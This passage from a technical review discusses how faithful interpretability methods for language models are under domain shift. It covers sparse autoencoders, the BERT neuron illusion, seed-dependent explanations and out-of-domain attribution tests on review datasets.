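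Other developers train a language model to answer questions in words about activations from the model under study, using activations for which they already know the right answers. An analyst can then ask about properties for which nobody has fitted a probe. But given an unfamiliar activation, the describing model can produce a fluent answer that reflects the question and its training more than the activation. Fluency makes such an error hard to notice, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as whether supplying a different activation changes the answer.

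### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no list of properties in advance. It learns a large *dictionary* of directions from unlabelled text and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, write its output as

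ĥ = Wz + b

An *encoder* reads the activation h and computes z, a list of feature strengths that are nearly all zero. Each column of W holds the direction for one feature, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary so that ĥ is close to h while few features are active. For example, if h has two numbers, the dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If h is (3, 4), the third feature alone reproduces it at a strength of 5. Real dictionaries are much larger. Lim and colleagues used 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 activation numbers at each position.

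A *transcoder* uses the same equation, but its encoder takes the input to a feed-forward block and its dictionary reconstructs the block's output. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, while an SAE breaks down a single activation.

Analysts usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The features stay the same from one text to the next, so analysts can reuse the names, which takes much less work than examining each text from scratch. But both the feature dictionary and the names depend on which texts someone chose to use.

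| Explainer | Fitted part | Text for fitting | Work for each new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' explainer | a BERT-based network | at least 5,000 texts with precomputed scores | one pass through the explainer |
| FastSHAP | an explainer and a surrogate | a set of inputs to the model | one pass through the explainer |
| AT2 | one coefficient per attention head | examples with sources removed at random | a weighted sum of attention weights |
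| Probe | a small classifier | labelled texts | one small calculation on an activation |
| SAE or transcoder | an encoder and a dictionary | a large unlabelled corpus | one pass through the encoder |
| Describing model | a language model | activations with questions and answers | generating a description |

### Activations from a new domain

Lim and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why dictionaries fail on new text. A model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. They measure this with the matrix M, the average of hhᵀ over many activations h. The r leading eigenvectors of M are the directions with the most *energy*, meaning the highest average squared activation, and they span the *active subspace*. New text can change this subspace, but the dictionary still reflects the old one.

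Let Π_new be the matrix that projects activations onto the active subspace for the new text, and Π_dec the matrix that projects them onto the r leading directions of the dictionary. The distance between the two subspaces is

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖_F

The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Δ is 0 if the subspaces coincide, and at most √(2r). If r is 1, each subspace is a line, and Δ is √2 × sin θ, where θ is the angle between the lines. At 30 degrees, Δ is about 0.71. If all the new activations lie along one line, projecting them onto the other loses sin² 30°, or 25 per cent, of their energy.

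With more dimensions the loss is no longer an exact function of Δ. Compared with the best subspace of the same size, Lim and colleagues prove that the dictionary's subspace loses between

(λ_r − λ_{r+1})/2 × Δ² and (λ₁ − λ_d)/2 × Δ²

of additional energy. The λs are the eigenvalues of M for the new text, from largest to smallest, and d is the number of activation numbers. Lim and colleagues call Δ the *faithfulness gap*, but the proof concerns lost energy. A direction with a lot of energy need not have much effect on the output. A dictionary's actual reconstruction ĥ also differs from a projection onto r directions, as they acknowledge.

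They first tested the theory on a small artificial network, gradually rotating and stretching its inputs. Δ and the reconstruction error rose together, as predicted. They then took dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, fitted to two general corpora, OpenWebText and the Pile, and tested them on three kinds of text. These were web pages collected after the models' training data (FineWeb), companies' financial filings (Edgar), and prompts designed to make models invent facts (HaluEval). The table shows Δ for r = 64, where the maximum is 11.31.

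| Explainer | Own corpus | FineWeb | Edgar | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| GPT-2 SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia SAE | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The transcoder results match the theory well: newer web pages barely increased Δ, while financial filings and HaluEval increased it a lot. The SAE results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because Δ was already near its maximum on the corpus used to train the SAEs. Either these SAEs describe their training text poorly, or Δ is a poor measure of how well an SAE works.

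### Correcting the dictionary

The *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer* (GAE) adjusts a fitted dictionary to new text in two steps.

1. It rotates the dictionary so that its leading directions lie in the new active subspace. The rotated dictionary is W̃ = U_new T U_decᵀ W, where the columns of U_new and U_dec are the leading directions of the new activations and of the old dictionary. T is the rotation that keeps W̃ as close as possible to W.
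2. It refits the dictionary by regression, so that the existing feature strengths reconstruct the new activations. One penalty discourages directions outside the new subspace, and another discourages moving far from W̃.

Both steps have exact formulas, so GAE requires no gradient training. It uses 2,000 unlabelled prompts to estimate the new subspace and 2,048 activations for the regression. With its settings already chosen, GAE took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2, compared with about 39 minutes to train a new explainer. For Pythia, the times were 2.9 seconds and about 4 hours.

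GAE does not change the encoder, so a text activates the same features at the same strengths as before. It changes only the directions assigned to those features. It therefore cannot add a feature for an idea that was missing from the original corpus. It could also change a feature's effect so much that the feature's old name no longer fits.

Lim and colleagues checked this second risk with features for nationalities, first names and professions, which they selected on the original corpus. On HaluEval, a feature's calculated effect on related words kept its sign in 93 to 96 per cent of cases after the correction. The average effect rose slightly, from 1.31 to 1.39 for nationality, for example. In a more striking case study, the effect of three features on nationality words changed from negative to positive, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers picked those features by their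 effect after the correction.

The two steps have different effects. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, with r = 32, rotation alone reduced Δ from 7.63 to 0 but lowered *normalised comprehensiveness*, a measure of how much the most important features affect the output, from 0.74 to 0.44. Rotation discards whatever the dictionary held outside its 32 leading directions, which may explain the fall. Refitting alone raised the score to 0.85 but left Δ at 5.88. The two steps together gave a score of 0.96 and a Δ of 1.59. The lowest Δ came with the worst score, so an analyst cannot use Δ to judge whether a correction has worked.

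### How much the new text mattered

Normalised comprehensiveness adapts the earlier measure to features. Lim and colleagues replace the model's activation with the explainer's reconstruction and record the logit of a target token. They then remove the 32 most important features and compute

(ℓ_all − ℓ_cut) / |ℓ_all − ℓ_none|

The three logits come from the reconstruction with all its features, with the top 32 removed, and with none. A score of 1 means that removing the top 32 features lowers the target token's logit as much as removing all of them. Scores can exceed 1 if the remaining features lower that logit, just as removing "not" from "not good" had a larger effect than removing both words.

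A second measure is the change in *cross-entropy*, the model's usual prediction loss, when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. This change should be close to zero. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, GAE raised normalised comprehensiveness from 0.737 to 0.963 and cut the cross-entropy change from 0.0473 to 0.0014.

Measuring how much of the original problem came from the new domain requires a score on unseen text from the explainer's own corpus, which these figures don't include. Lim and colleagues report such scores in an appendix. The table gives normalised comprehensiveness for the three explainers with a stated in-domain score.

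| Explainer | Dictionary | In-domain | FineWeb | Edgar | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | original | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| GPT-2 transcoder | corrected | 1.109 | 1.494 | 1.618 | 0.963 |
| Pythia transcoder | original | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Pythia transcoder | corrected | 0.820 | 1.354 | 1.652 | 1.693 |
| Pythia SAE | original | 1.438 | 1.536 | 1.690 | 1.425 |
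| Pythia SAE | corrected | 1.508 | 1.677 | 1.946 | 1.885 |

The original dictionaries scored higher out-of-domain than in-domain in seven of the nine comparisons. The other two were both on HaluEval, where the Pythia SAE's score fell by only 0.013 and the GPT-2 transcoder's fell from 1.011 to 0.737. GAE recovered about four-fifths of the transcoder's loss. Scores are only roughly comparable across corpora because the prompts and target tokens differ, but these results give little support to the paper's claim that explanations generally become less faithful on new text.

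The GPT-2 transcoder's results also cast doubt on the proposed cause, an outdated dictionary. Its Δ was almost the same on Edgar (9.79) and HaluEval (9.97), but its score fell only on HaluEval. If the dictionary were the cause, training a new transcoder on HaluEval text should have solved the problem, but the new one scored 0.528, lower than the original. Fine-tuning the original transcoder on HaluEval improved the cross-entropy change to 0.0105, but normalised comprehensiveness worsened, falling to 0.579.

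GAE improved normalised comprehensiveness in every column of the table, including in-domain. Lim and colleagues attribute the in-domain gain to small differences between any sample of text and the full corpus. If they are right, some of the gain on new domains probably comes from fitting the dictionary to a sample that resembles the test text, and would occur even without a change of domain.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. Lim and colleagues chose GAE's settings separately for each kind of text, using the same two measures on other prompts from the same source. This tuning is legitimate, but an analyst with a new corpus would have to repeat it, and the reported running times exclude it. The main comparisons also have no error bars. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, the cross-entropy change was 0.0014 with 2,048 activations, 0.0121 with 4,096 and 0.0018 with 8,192. The best figure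 may therefore be partly due to chance.

Correcting a public SAE with 131,072 features on the larger Llama-3.1-8B took about 30 seconds, compared with almost five and a half hours for fine-tuning. Normalised comprehensiveness on HaluEval rose from 0.7892 to 0.7936, and the cross-entropy change fell from 0.0652 to 0.0602. These are small improvements on a single dataset, with no in-domain score for comparison.

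According to Lim and colleagues, a 2025 blog post by Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported that SAE features did worse on out-of-domain tasks than baselines that use the dense activations. This result concerns how useful the features are for a task, not whether they faithfully describe the model. It still suggests that a classifier built from SAE features may do poorly on new kinds of text.

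### Attribution scores for learned features

Analysts can also combine fitted explainers with the attribution methods described earlier. Xie and Al-Moubayed used an SAE to turn GPT-2 Small's activations into features, then fitted probes that predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from those features. They used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

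When the probe was a small neural network, SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of input times gradient ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. However, they correlated only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and none reliably predicted whether a feature favoured "wonderful" or "awful". Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

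For a linear probe, SHAP values matched the measured effects poorly, with a correlation of 0.256 for size and −0.054 for direction. Sampling error cannot explain this, because SHAP values are exact for a linear function. However, SHAP was explaining the probe, while the experiment tested GPT-2, and the probe may have relied on features that matter little when GPT-2 chooses between those two words.

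Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activation had changed. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

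The deletions did move GPT-2's preference in the expected direction in 77 per cent of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect. SHAP may also have missed features that only the deleted word activates, because they have little activation to score in the shortened sentence. Both the probe and the tests used film reviews, so SHAP missed these features even without a change of domain. Finding no high-scoring feature after a deletion therefore does not show that no feature was responsible.

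## Why a method with nothing fitted can be run on any corpus

A probe or a trained explainer can be wrong about a text because the text is unlike the corpus used to fit it. Gradients avoid this source of error because they aren't fitted to anything. This is a good reason to prefer unfitted methods on a new corpus, but it shows only that an analyst can run them there, and their scores may still be unfaithful for other reasons.

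### The argument

In the paper on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues write an attribution as a function of the model, the input and the output. With the baseline included, this becomes

scores = A(f, x, y, b)

where f is the model, x the text, y the chosen output and b the baseline. For leave-one-out, A consists only of deletions and subtractions, with no number that anyone estimated from a corpus. A learned explainer needs something more:

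scores = A(f, x, y, b, φ), with φ fitted to a corpus D

Refitting a learned explainer on a corpus other than D may change its scores, even if f, x, y and b stay the same. Leave-one-out is not fitted to any corpus, so its scores do not depend on D. A text is out-of-domain for an explainer only if it differs from the corpus used to fit that explainer, so no text is out-of-domain for leave-one-out.

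A method can be run on any corpus because nothing in it is fitted, not because it is post-hoc. Probes and sparse autoencoders are also post-hoc, but they are fitted to a dataset. In their survey of post-hoc methods, Madsen and colleagues mark which ones need an extra dataset or an extra model. Gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP have neither mark. Probes for linguistic information need a dataset, and Polyjuice, which rewrites texts to show what would change a prediction, needs both.

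Fitted parameters can fail badly in a new domain. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize* (2026) tested classifiers that use the activations of selected neurons to predict whether a model is making something up. Moving a classifier to another domain lowered its AUROC by an average of 0.220 across five models. Some classifiers did worse than guessing because neurons that signalled errors in one domain signalled correct answers in another.

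### Limits of the argument

A method that appears to have nothing fitted can still depend on a corpus through SHAP's background sample or a model that fills in words. The choice of method can also depend on a corpus, as when an analyst compares ten methods on film reviews and keeps the best one. One choice among ten depends far less on the corpus than millions of fitted parameters do, but the chosen method could still be wrong for trial reports.

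The model f is itself fitted, and the scores should reflect that because they describe f. But f also limits which texts the analyst can use. BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and the average trial report is more than nine times as long. The analyst has to cut each report into pieces, and the scores then explain predictions about the pieces.

An unfitted method can be unfaithful in every domain. For the phrase "not good", input times gradient gives scores that add up to −4.5 instead of −1.5, whatever the corpus. The size of the error can also vary between domains, even though A stays the same. A gradient accurately predicts the effect of removing a word only if the model's output changes at a nearly constant rate as the word is gradually removed. If the output changes steadily on film reviews but erratically on trial reports, the same formula will be less faithful on the trial reports.

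Even faithful scores may not help the person reading them. According to social science research cited in Madsen and colleagues' survey, effective explanations pick out one or two causes. A heat map over thousands of tokens does not do this by itself. A reader who knows films but not clinical trials may also be unable to tell whether a highlighted term was a sensible reason for the prediction.

### Explaining a wrong prediction

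The method does not require the model to be right. Suppose someone uses the two-word classifier to decide whether sentences in trial reports contain good or bad news, and gives it "The drug did not cause serious side effects." The only word in this sentence that the classifier responds to is "not", so S is −0.5 and it wrongly predicts "negative".

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of −0.5 and every other word a score of 0, which explains the error completely and accurately. The classifier gives no weight to the side effects and counts "not" as mild criticism, as it might be in a film review. A heat map that highlighted "serious side effects" might look more sensible, but it would suggest that the classifier used those words and weighted them wrongly. A developer might then collect more training sentences about side effects. The leave-one-out scores can also be used to predict further errors,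 since any sentence with "not" and without "good" will get the same S.

The survey gives accountability as a main reason for explaining models, because people need to know why a harmful mistake happened. Such mistakes may well be more common on text unlike the training data. A method that an analyst can run on such text after a mistake is therefore useful, even when the model should never have been used on that text.

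### From one text to many

An attribution explains one output, but people often want to know how a word usually affects a model's outputs. They might average the word's attribution scores over a corpus, but the average depends on which corpus they chose.

In the two-word classifier, the leave-one-out score of "good" is +2 in a text without "not" and −1 in a text with it. If one in ten texts containing "good" also contains "not", the average score is +1.7. If eight in ten do, it is −0.4. Because averaging makes the result depend on a D again, "good" seems to favour "positive" in one corpus and "negative" in the other, even though the classifier is the same and every individual score is correct.

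Real corpora may differ less than this. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) compared the scores of words that appeared in four datasets with similar content, and found strong correlations for all four attribution methods. But one of those methods had performed poorly when the researchers checked its scores by removing words, so a method can apparently be consistent across corpora without being faithful.

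### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a summary from one corpus can be misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without fine-tuning it. The sentences came from Quora questions, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes at a special token representing the whole text. Each number is the activation of one *neuron*.

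To find out what a neuron responds to, they took the ten sentences from one corpus that activated it most and looked for something in common. This standard technique has no fitted parameters. On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering dataset, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

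The researchers then tested how common such patterns were. Two people examined each set of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether its sentences were the most activating ones or chosen at random. Some sets came from random directions, which combine all 768 activations with random weights.

| The ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed |
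|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. That average is rough because it probably comes from well under 25 neurons, given that the counts for the four corpora add up to 25 sets.

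Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together within each region, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, people are quick to see patterns, and some annotators found them far more readily than others.

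Some neurons behaved consistently across corpora. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In each corpus, this held for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs. It held in all four corpora for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

BERT computed every activation correctly. The error arose only when someone treated ten sentences from one corpus as evidence about all text. The study concerned neurons, not scores for input words, but an analyst takes the same step whenever they conclude from a few heat maps that a model "uses" a certain word.

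### Later work on the illusion

Naming a neuron can be treated as a form of fitting. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches human labels, while naming searches a list C for the concept that best matches a neuron on a dataset D. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen concept is within

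2 × √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2|D|) )

of the best concept on the list. With 10,000 concepts, 50,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.023. But the proof assumes that D is a random sample of the inputs of interest. A guarantee based on Quora questions would therefore tell an analyst nothing about novels. Their experiments used image models, though the proof doesn't depend on the type of input.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends choosing the dataset carefully or confirming an explanation on several datasets. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, drew their prompts from the Pile, which mixes code, books and academic writing. They selected neurons whose output weights promote a particular next word. This selection uses no corpus, so changing the corpus would not change which neurons are selected. They still needed text to explain when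 attention heads activate those neurons, and for GPT-2 Large the explanations predicted this only slightly better than guessing, with an average score of 0.575 compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

*DUNE* (2026) found a related problem in a more recent model, Gemma 3 270M, where one neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The neuron's description still scored 0.93 in an automatic evaluation, so a high score doesn't rule out a second, unrelated use for the neuron.

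In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested machine-written labels for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-27B, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert between the two without changing a word. Features whose labels described a topic failed to respond up to four times as often when the same content was in Serbian as when it was reworded in English. They also missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. Karne acknowledges that the fourfold figure is an upper bound, because the test included only features that had already responded to both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase. That selection doesn't favour either Serbian alphabet, so the difference between alphabets is more reliable.

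### Equally accurate models

A summary can also fail because it comes from one model. Suppose every negative review in a corpus contains both "dull" and "boring", and no positive review contains either. One classifier could rely only on "dull" and another only on "boring". Both would be perfectly accurate, but faithful explanations of the same review would highlight different words, and neither could show which word matters more in film reviews. Researchers call having many different but equally good models the *Rashomon effect*. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) found that the measured disagreement between explanations also depends on how researchers tune the models and which metric they use.

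In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in a language model. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model similar to BERT, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. The runs used the same 8,000 articles and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the articles, the starting weights of the final layers and which neurons were switched off during training. They selected 100 models with accuracies between 95.0 and 95.7 per cent, too close to distinguish statistically.

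They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the models' predictions for two news texts of about 50 tokens each. The models agreed on the label, but their explanations had an average correlation of only 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other. For another article, models from two seeds relied mainly on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a model from a third seed gave more weight to political actors, such as "government" and "European Union". Someone who saw only the third model's explanation might conclude that naming political actors distinguishes French news from opinion.

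Relevance propagation is deterministic for a given model, so the disagreement did not come from random sampling in the explainer. It could reflect a mixture of real differences between the models and errors in the method, which the experiment did not separate. Two texts are also too few to show how large the effect usually is.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) found much better agreement on an easy task in a follow-up, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James", with the name determining the class. Explanations from 100 equally accurate models were nearly identical and highlighted the name. When they replaced "James" with a random word, the absence of "John" became the only sign of that class, and the average correlation between explanations fell to about 0.7. Relevance propagation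 can score only words that are present, so it had no correct word to highlight in sentences without "John".

On real tasks, an analyst should find out whether a disagreement between explanations comes from the models or from the explainer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) did this for tabular data by changing one random seed at a time. On two small datasets, retraining the model usually caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, while on two larger ones SHAP's randomness caused more. Rerunning the explainer on a fixed model takes much less compute than retraining, so it makes sense to check the explainer first.

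A stable explanation of one model can still mislead researchers who want to learn about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) trained models on 81 datasets and compared the ten best for each. In one case, a feature ranked first of 20 for one model and eleventh for another, though the two models were almost equally accurate. To answer questions about the data, researchers need evidence from the data itself, such as how often a word occurs in each class.

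Models that are equally accurate on one corpus may also differ in accuracy on another. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared BERT models pretrained and fine-tuned with different seeds. On text like the fine-tuning data, pairs of models gave the same answer more than 90 per cent of the time on all but one task. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat common shortcuts, agreement was 88 per cent for models that shared a pretraining seed and 82 per cent for those that did not. Two models that seem interchangeable on film reviews may therefore give different predictions on trial reports, so an analyst who needs to explain one of those predictions has to run the method on the model that made it.

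## Tests of faithfulness on new domains

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested whether attribution scores for BERT are as faithful on unfamiliar text as on familiar text. Accuracy fell on the unfamiliar text, as it usually does, but the faithfulness scores of the explanations often rose, although the researchers had expected them to fall too. The scores of randomly chosen words also often rose, so the increases are weak evidence of better explanations.

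### Six sets of reviews

The experiment used two groups of three datasets. The first contains sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and Yelp reviews, all labelled positive or negative. The second contains Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, labelled positive, neutral or negative.

Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT on each dataset separately. They tested each classifier on new reviews from its own dataset (6 in-domain tests) and, without retraining, on the other two datasets in its group (12 out-of-domain tests). In every out-of-domain test, the classifier's F1 score was lower than on its own dataset, by 0.1 to 10.7 points out of 100.

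They scored the words in each review with attention weights, *scaled attention* (attention times gradient), input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. For comparison, they also ranked the words by random scores. This *random baseline* is different from the baseline inputs that stand for missing text.

### Normalised metrics

Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how much confidence a classifier has to lose. If its confidence is 0.95 for the full text and 0.5 for an empty one, removing words can easily cause a large drop. If its confidence starts at 0.6, the same words may cause a much smaller one. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore compared each drop with the drop for an empty input, in which every token vector is zero. Call this drop D. When D is positive, their formulas simplify to

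normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, m(x) − m(x without the rationale)) / D

normalised sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(the rationale alone)) / D

As before, m is the probability of the class predicted from the full text. Higher scores are now better for both measures. The published scores are averages over rationales containing the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens.

For "not good", the two-word classifier has a D of 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. With "not" as the rationale, normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.20/0.32, or about 0.4, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.70/0.32, or about 2.2. The formulas can give values outside the range of 0 to 1 that Chrysostomou and Aletras describe for both measures, because removing one word can lower confidence more than removing them all.

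The measures also become unstable when D is close to zero, which happens if the classifier predicts the same class for an empty input. This could well happen with the music reviews, since about 94 per cent of them belong to one class. An input made of zero vectors is also unusual for BERT.

### The random baseline

Even normalised scores can be misleading when the text changes. For the classifier fine-tuned on Yelp, the sufficiency of scaled attention rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST, but the sufficiency of random scores rose more, from 0.23 to 0.41. Scaled attention's margin over random scores therefore fell from 0.09 to 0.04, so its higher sufficiency on SST does not show that the explanations became more faithful.

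In other cases the margin grew. When the classifier fine-tuned on SST was tested on IMDB, scaled attention's margin in comprehensiveness rose from 0.20 to 0.31. Comparing a method with random scores can also show that it doesn't work. For the classifier fine-tuned on instrument reviews and tested on pantry reviews, plain attention reached a comprehensiveness of 0.22, below the 0.27 for random scores, while scaled attention reached 0.51. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method out of domain only if it beats random scores, and they treat a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness.

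The following margins over random scores are averages of their results. Each classifier and each test set has the same weight in the in-domain and out-of-domain columns, so one unusual dataset cannot easily produce a difference between the columns.

| Method | Sufficiency, in-domain | Sufficiency, out-of-domain | Comprehensiveness, in-domain | Comprehensiveness, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
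| Scaled attention | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Input times gradient | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The average margins over the random baseline hardly changed, and the choice of method mattered far more than the change of domain. Scaled attention's average comprehensiveness rose from 0.39 to 0.45, but the random baseline also rose, from 0.18 to 0.22, which accounts for most of the apparent improvement. The classifiers evidently lost more confidence on unfamiliar reviews, whichever words were removed.

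The averages were stable, but classifiers differed in how easy they were to explain on new text. On each measure, scaled attention's margin grew in 6 of the 12 out-of-domain tests, shrank in 5 and stayed the same in 1. For the IMDB classifier, the margin shrank on both new datasets and both measures, with sufficiency falling from 0.23 to 0.11 on SST. Every margin grew for the SST classifier, so an analyst who had tested only that classifier would have reached the opposite conclusion.

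The changes of domain are also fairly small. All six datasets contain reviews, the task is always to judge sentiment, and words such as "terrible" mean much the same for a film and a restaurant. The results therefore provide little evidence about a film-review classifier applied to clinical-trial reports.

### Words from the original domain

The highlighted words often reflected the classifier's training data. In the pantry review "Delicious and at a good price. would recommend", scaled attention highlighted "delicious" for the classifier fine-tuned on pantry reviews. It gave more weight to general terms such as "good" and "would recommend" for the two classifiers fine-tuned on music and instrument reviews. These explanations may still be faithful, since those two classifiers probably learned little about "delicious".

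Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared word rankings from classifiers trained on different datasets. Rankings from integrated gradients and input times gradient were strongly correlated across classifiers, but those from DeepLIFT and scaled attention were not. The strong correlations may not mean that the classifiers worked alike. Both gradient methods multiply gradients by the word's vector, and all the classifiers started from the same pretrained BERT, so words with long vectors could have ranked highly in every classifier.

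### HardKuma and FRESH on new reviews

In the same study, Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two designs that select words before predicting. They measured how accurate the predictions were but assumed faithfulness, because the final classifier sees only the selected words. They measured faithfulness directly for the post-hoc methods, so their results cannot be used to rank the two designs against those methods.

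In 9 of the 12 out-of-domain tests, HardKuma's performance did not differ significantly from that of a similar model that read the full text. The same was true of FRESH in 5 tests when it used scaled attention or DeepLIFT to choose the words. These counts make HardKuma look better than it was, because it was compared with an older recurrent network, while FRESH was compared with BERT. FRESH with scaled attention had a higher F1 score than HardKuma in 11 of the 12 tests.

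Two models can also show no significant difference when their results are poor or unstable. After training on SST, HardKuma averaged 65.7 on IMDB, compared with 71.9 for the full-text model. The difference was not significant because HardKuma's five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.1. After training on IMDB, HardKuma scored 47.2 on Yelp and the full-text model scored 41.0. Both scores are worse than guessing, which would score about 50 because Yelp has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

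FRESH failed worst when moved from Yelp to SST. With scaled attention it scored 59.3, while BERT scored 86.8 with the full sentences. The rationales were still faithful by design, but the final classifier often got the wrong answer from them.

The length of HardKuma's rationales depended heavily on the domain it was trained on. After training on SST it kept 56.8 per cent of the words in SST sentences, but after training on Yelp it kept only 14.1 per cent. The extractor trained on Yelp sometimes appeared to have learned to keep a fixed number of words instead of a fixed proportion. It kept about 11 words on both Yelp and IMDB, although IMDB reviews are longer. A short rationale on new text may therefore reflect the extractor's training more than how many words a good prediction needs.

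### Training for more faithful explanations

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, repeated the post-hoc tests on the same datasets after training BERT differently. Their procedure, REGEX, makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes in the input and trains its attention weights to resemble integrated gradients scores, both on full texts and on texts with the lowest-scoring words masked. Training with REGEX takes 2.1 times as long as usual.

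REGEX raised most of the scores. For the IMDB classifier, the sufficiency of scaled attention rose from 0.55 to 0.82 in-domain and from 0.35 to 0.72 on SST. Random scores changed little in these two cases, so the improvement was more than a general rise in scores. When Li and colleagues left out the first part of the procedure, which makes the classifier less sensitive, scaled attention's sufficiency on SST fell from 0.68 to 0.54. Leaving out the second part lowered it only to 0.66. Most of the gain on SST therefore came from the first part, which may also have made the classifier less erratic when words were missing.

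But some of the gains disappear when compared with the random baseline. For the classifier trained on music reviews and tested on instrument reviews, the sufficiency of scaled attention rose from 0.54 to 0.75, while that of random scores rose from 0.29 to 0.60, so its lead over random scores fell from 0.25 to 0.15. The classifier had become better at keeping its prediction when given almost any part of the review.

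Except for Yelp, Li and colleagues report higher faithfulness scores in-domain than out-of-domain, which seems to contradict the earlier study. Their figures support this difference only weakly. The in-domain score was higher in 54 of 110 comparisons across 11 of the 12 out-of-domain pairs, five methods and two measures.

Subtracting the random scores gives their claim somewhat more support. Scaled attention's sufficiency margin was smaller out-of-domain in 9 of those 11 pairs, though its comprehensiveness margin was smaller in only 5. REGEX trained the attention weights and masked words only in the original domain, so part of its benefit may not carry over. The ordinary classifiers had no such training, which could explain why the two studies differ.

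The figures for ordinary classifiers match those of Chrysostomou and Aletras, but REGEX's scores average over a different set of rationale lengths, including some of only 1 and 5 per cent of the text. Shorter rationales usually lower both measures, so this difference probably does not explain REGEX's advantage. A more serious problem is that the scores come from models trained in different ways, so they are hard to compare even on identical text.

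### Comparing different models

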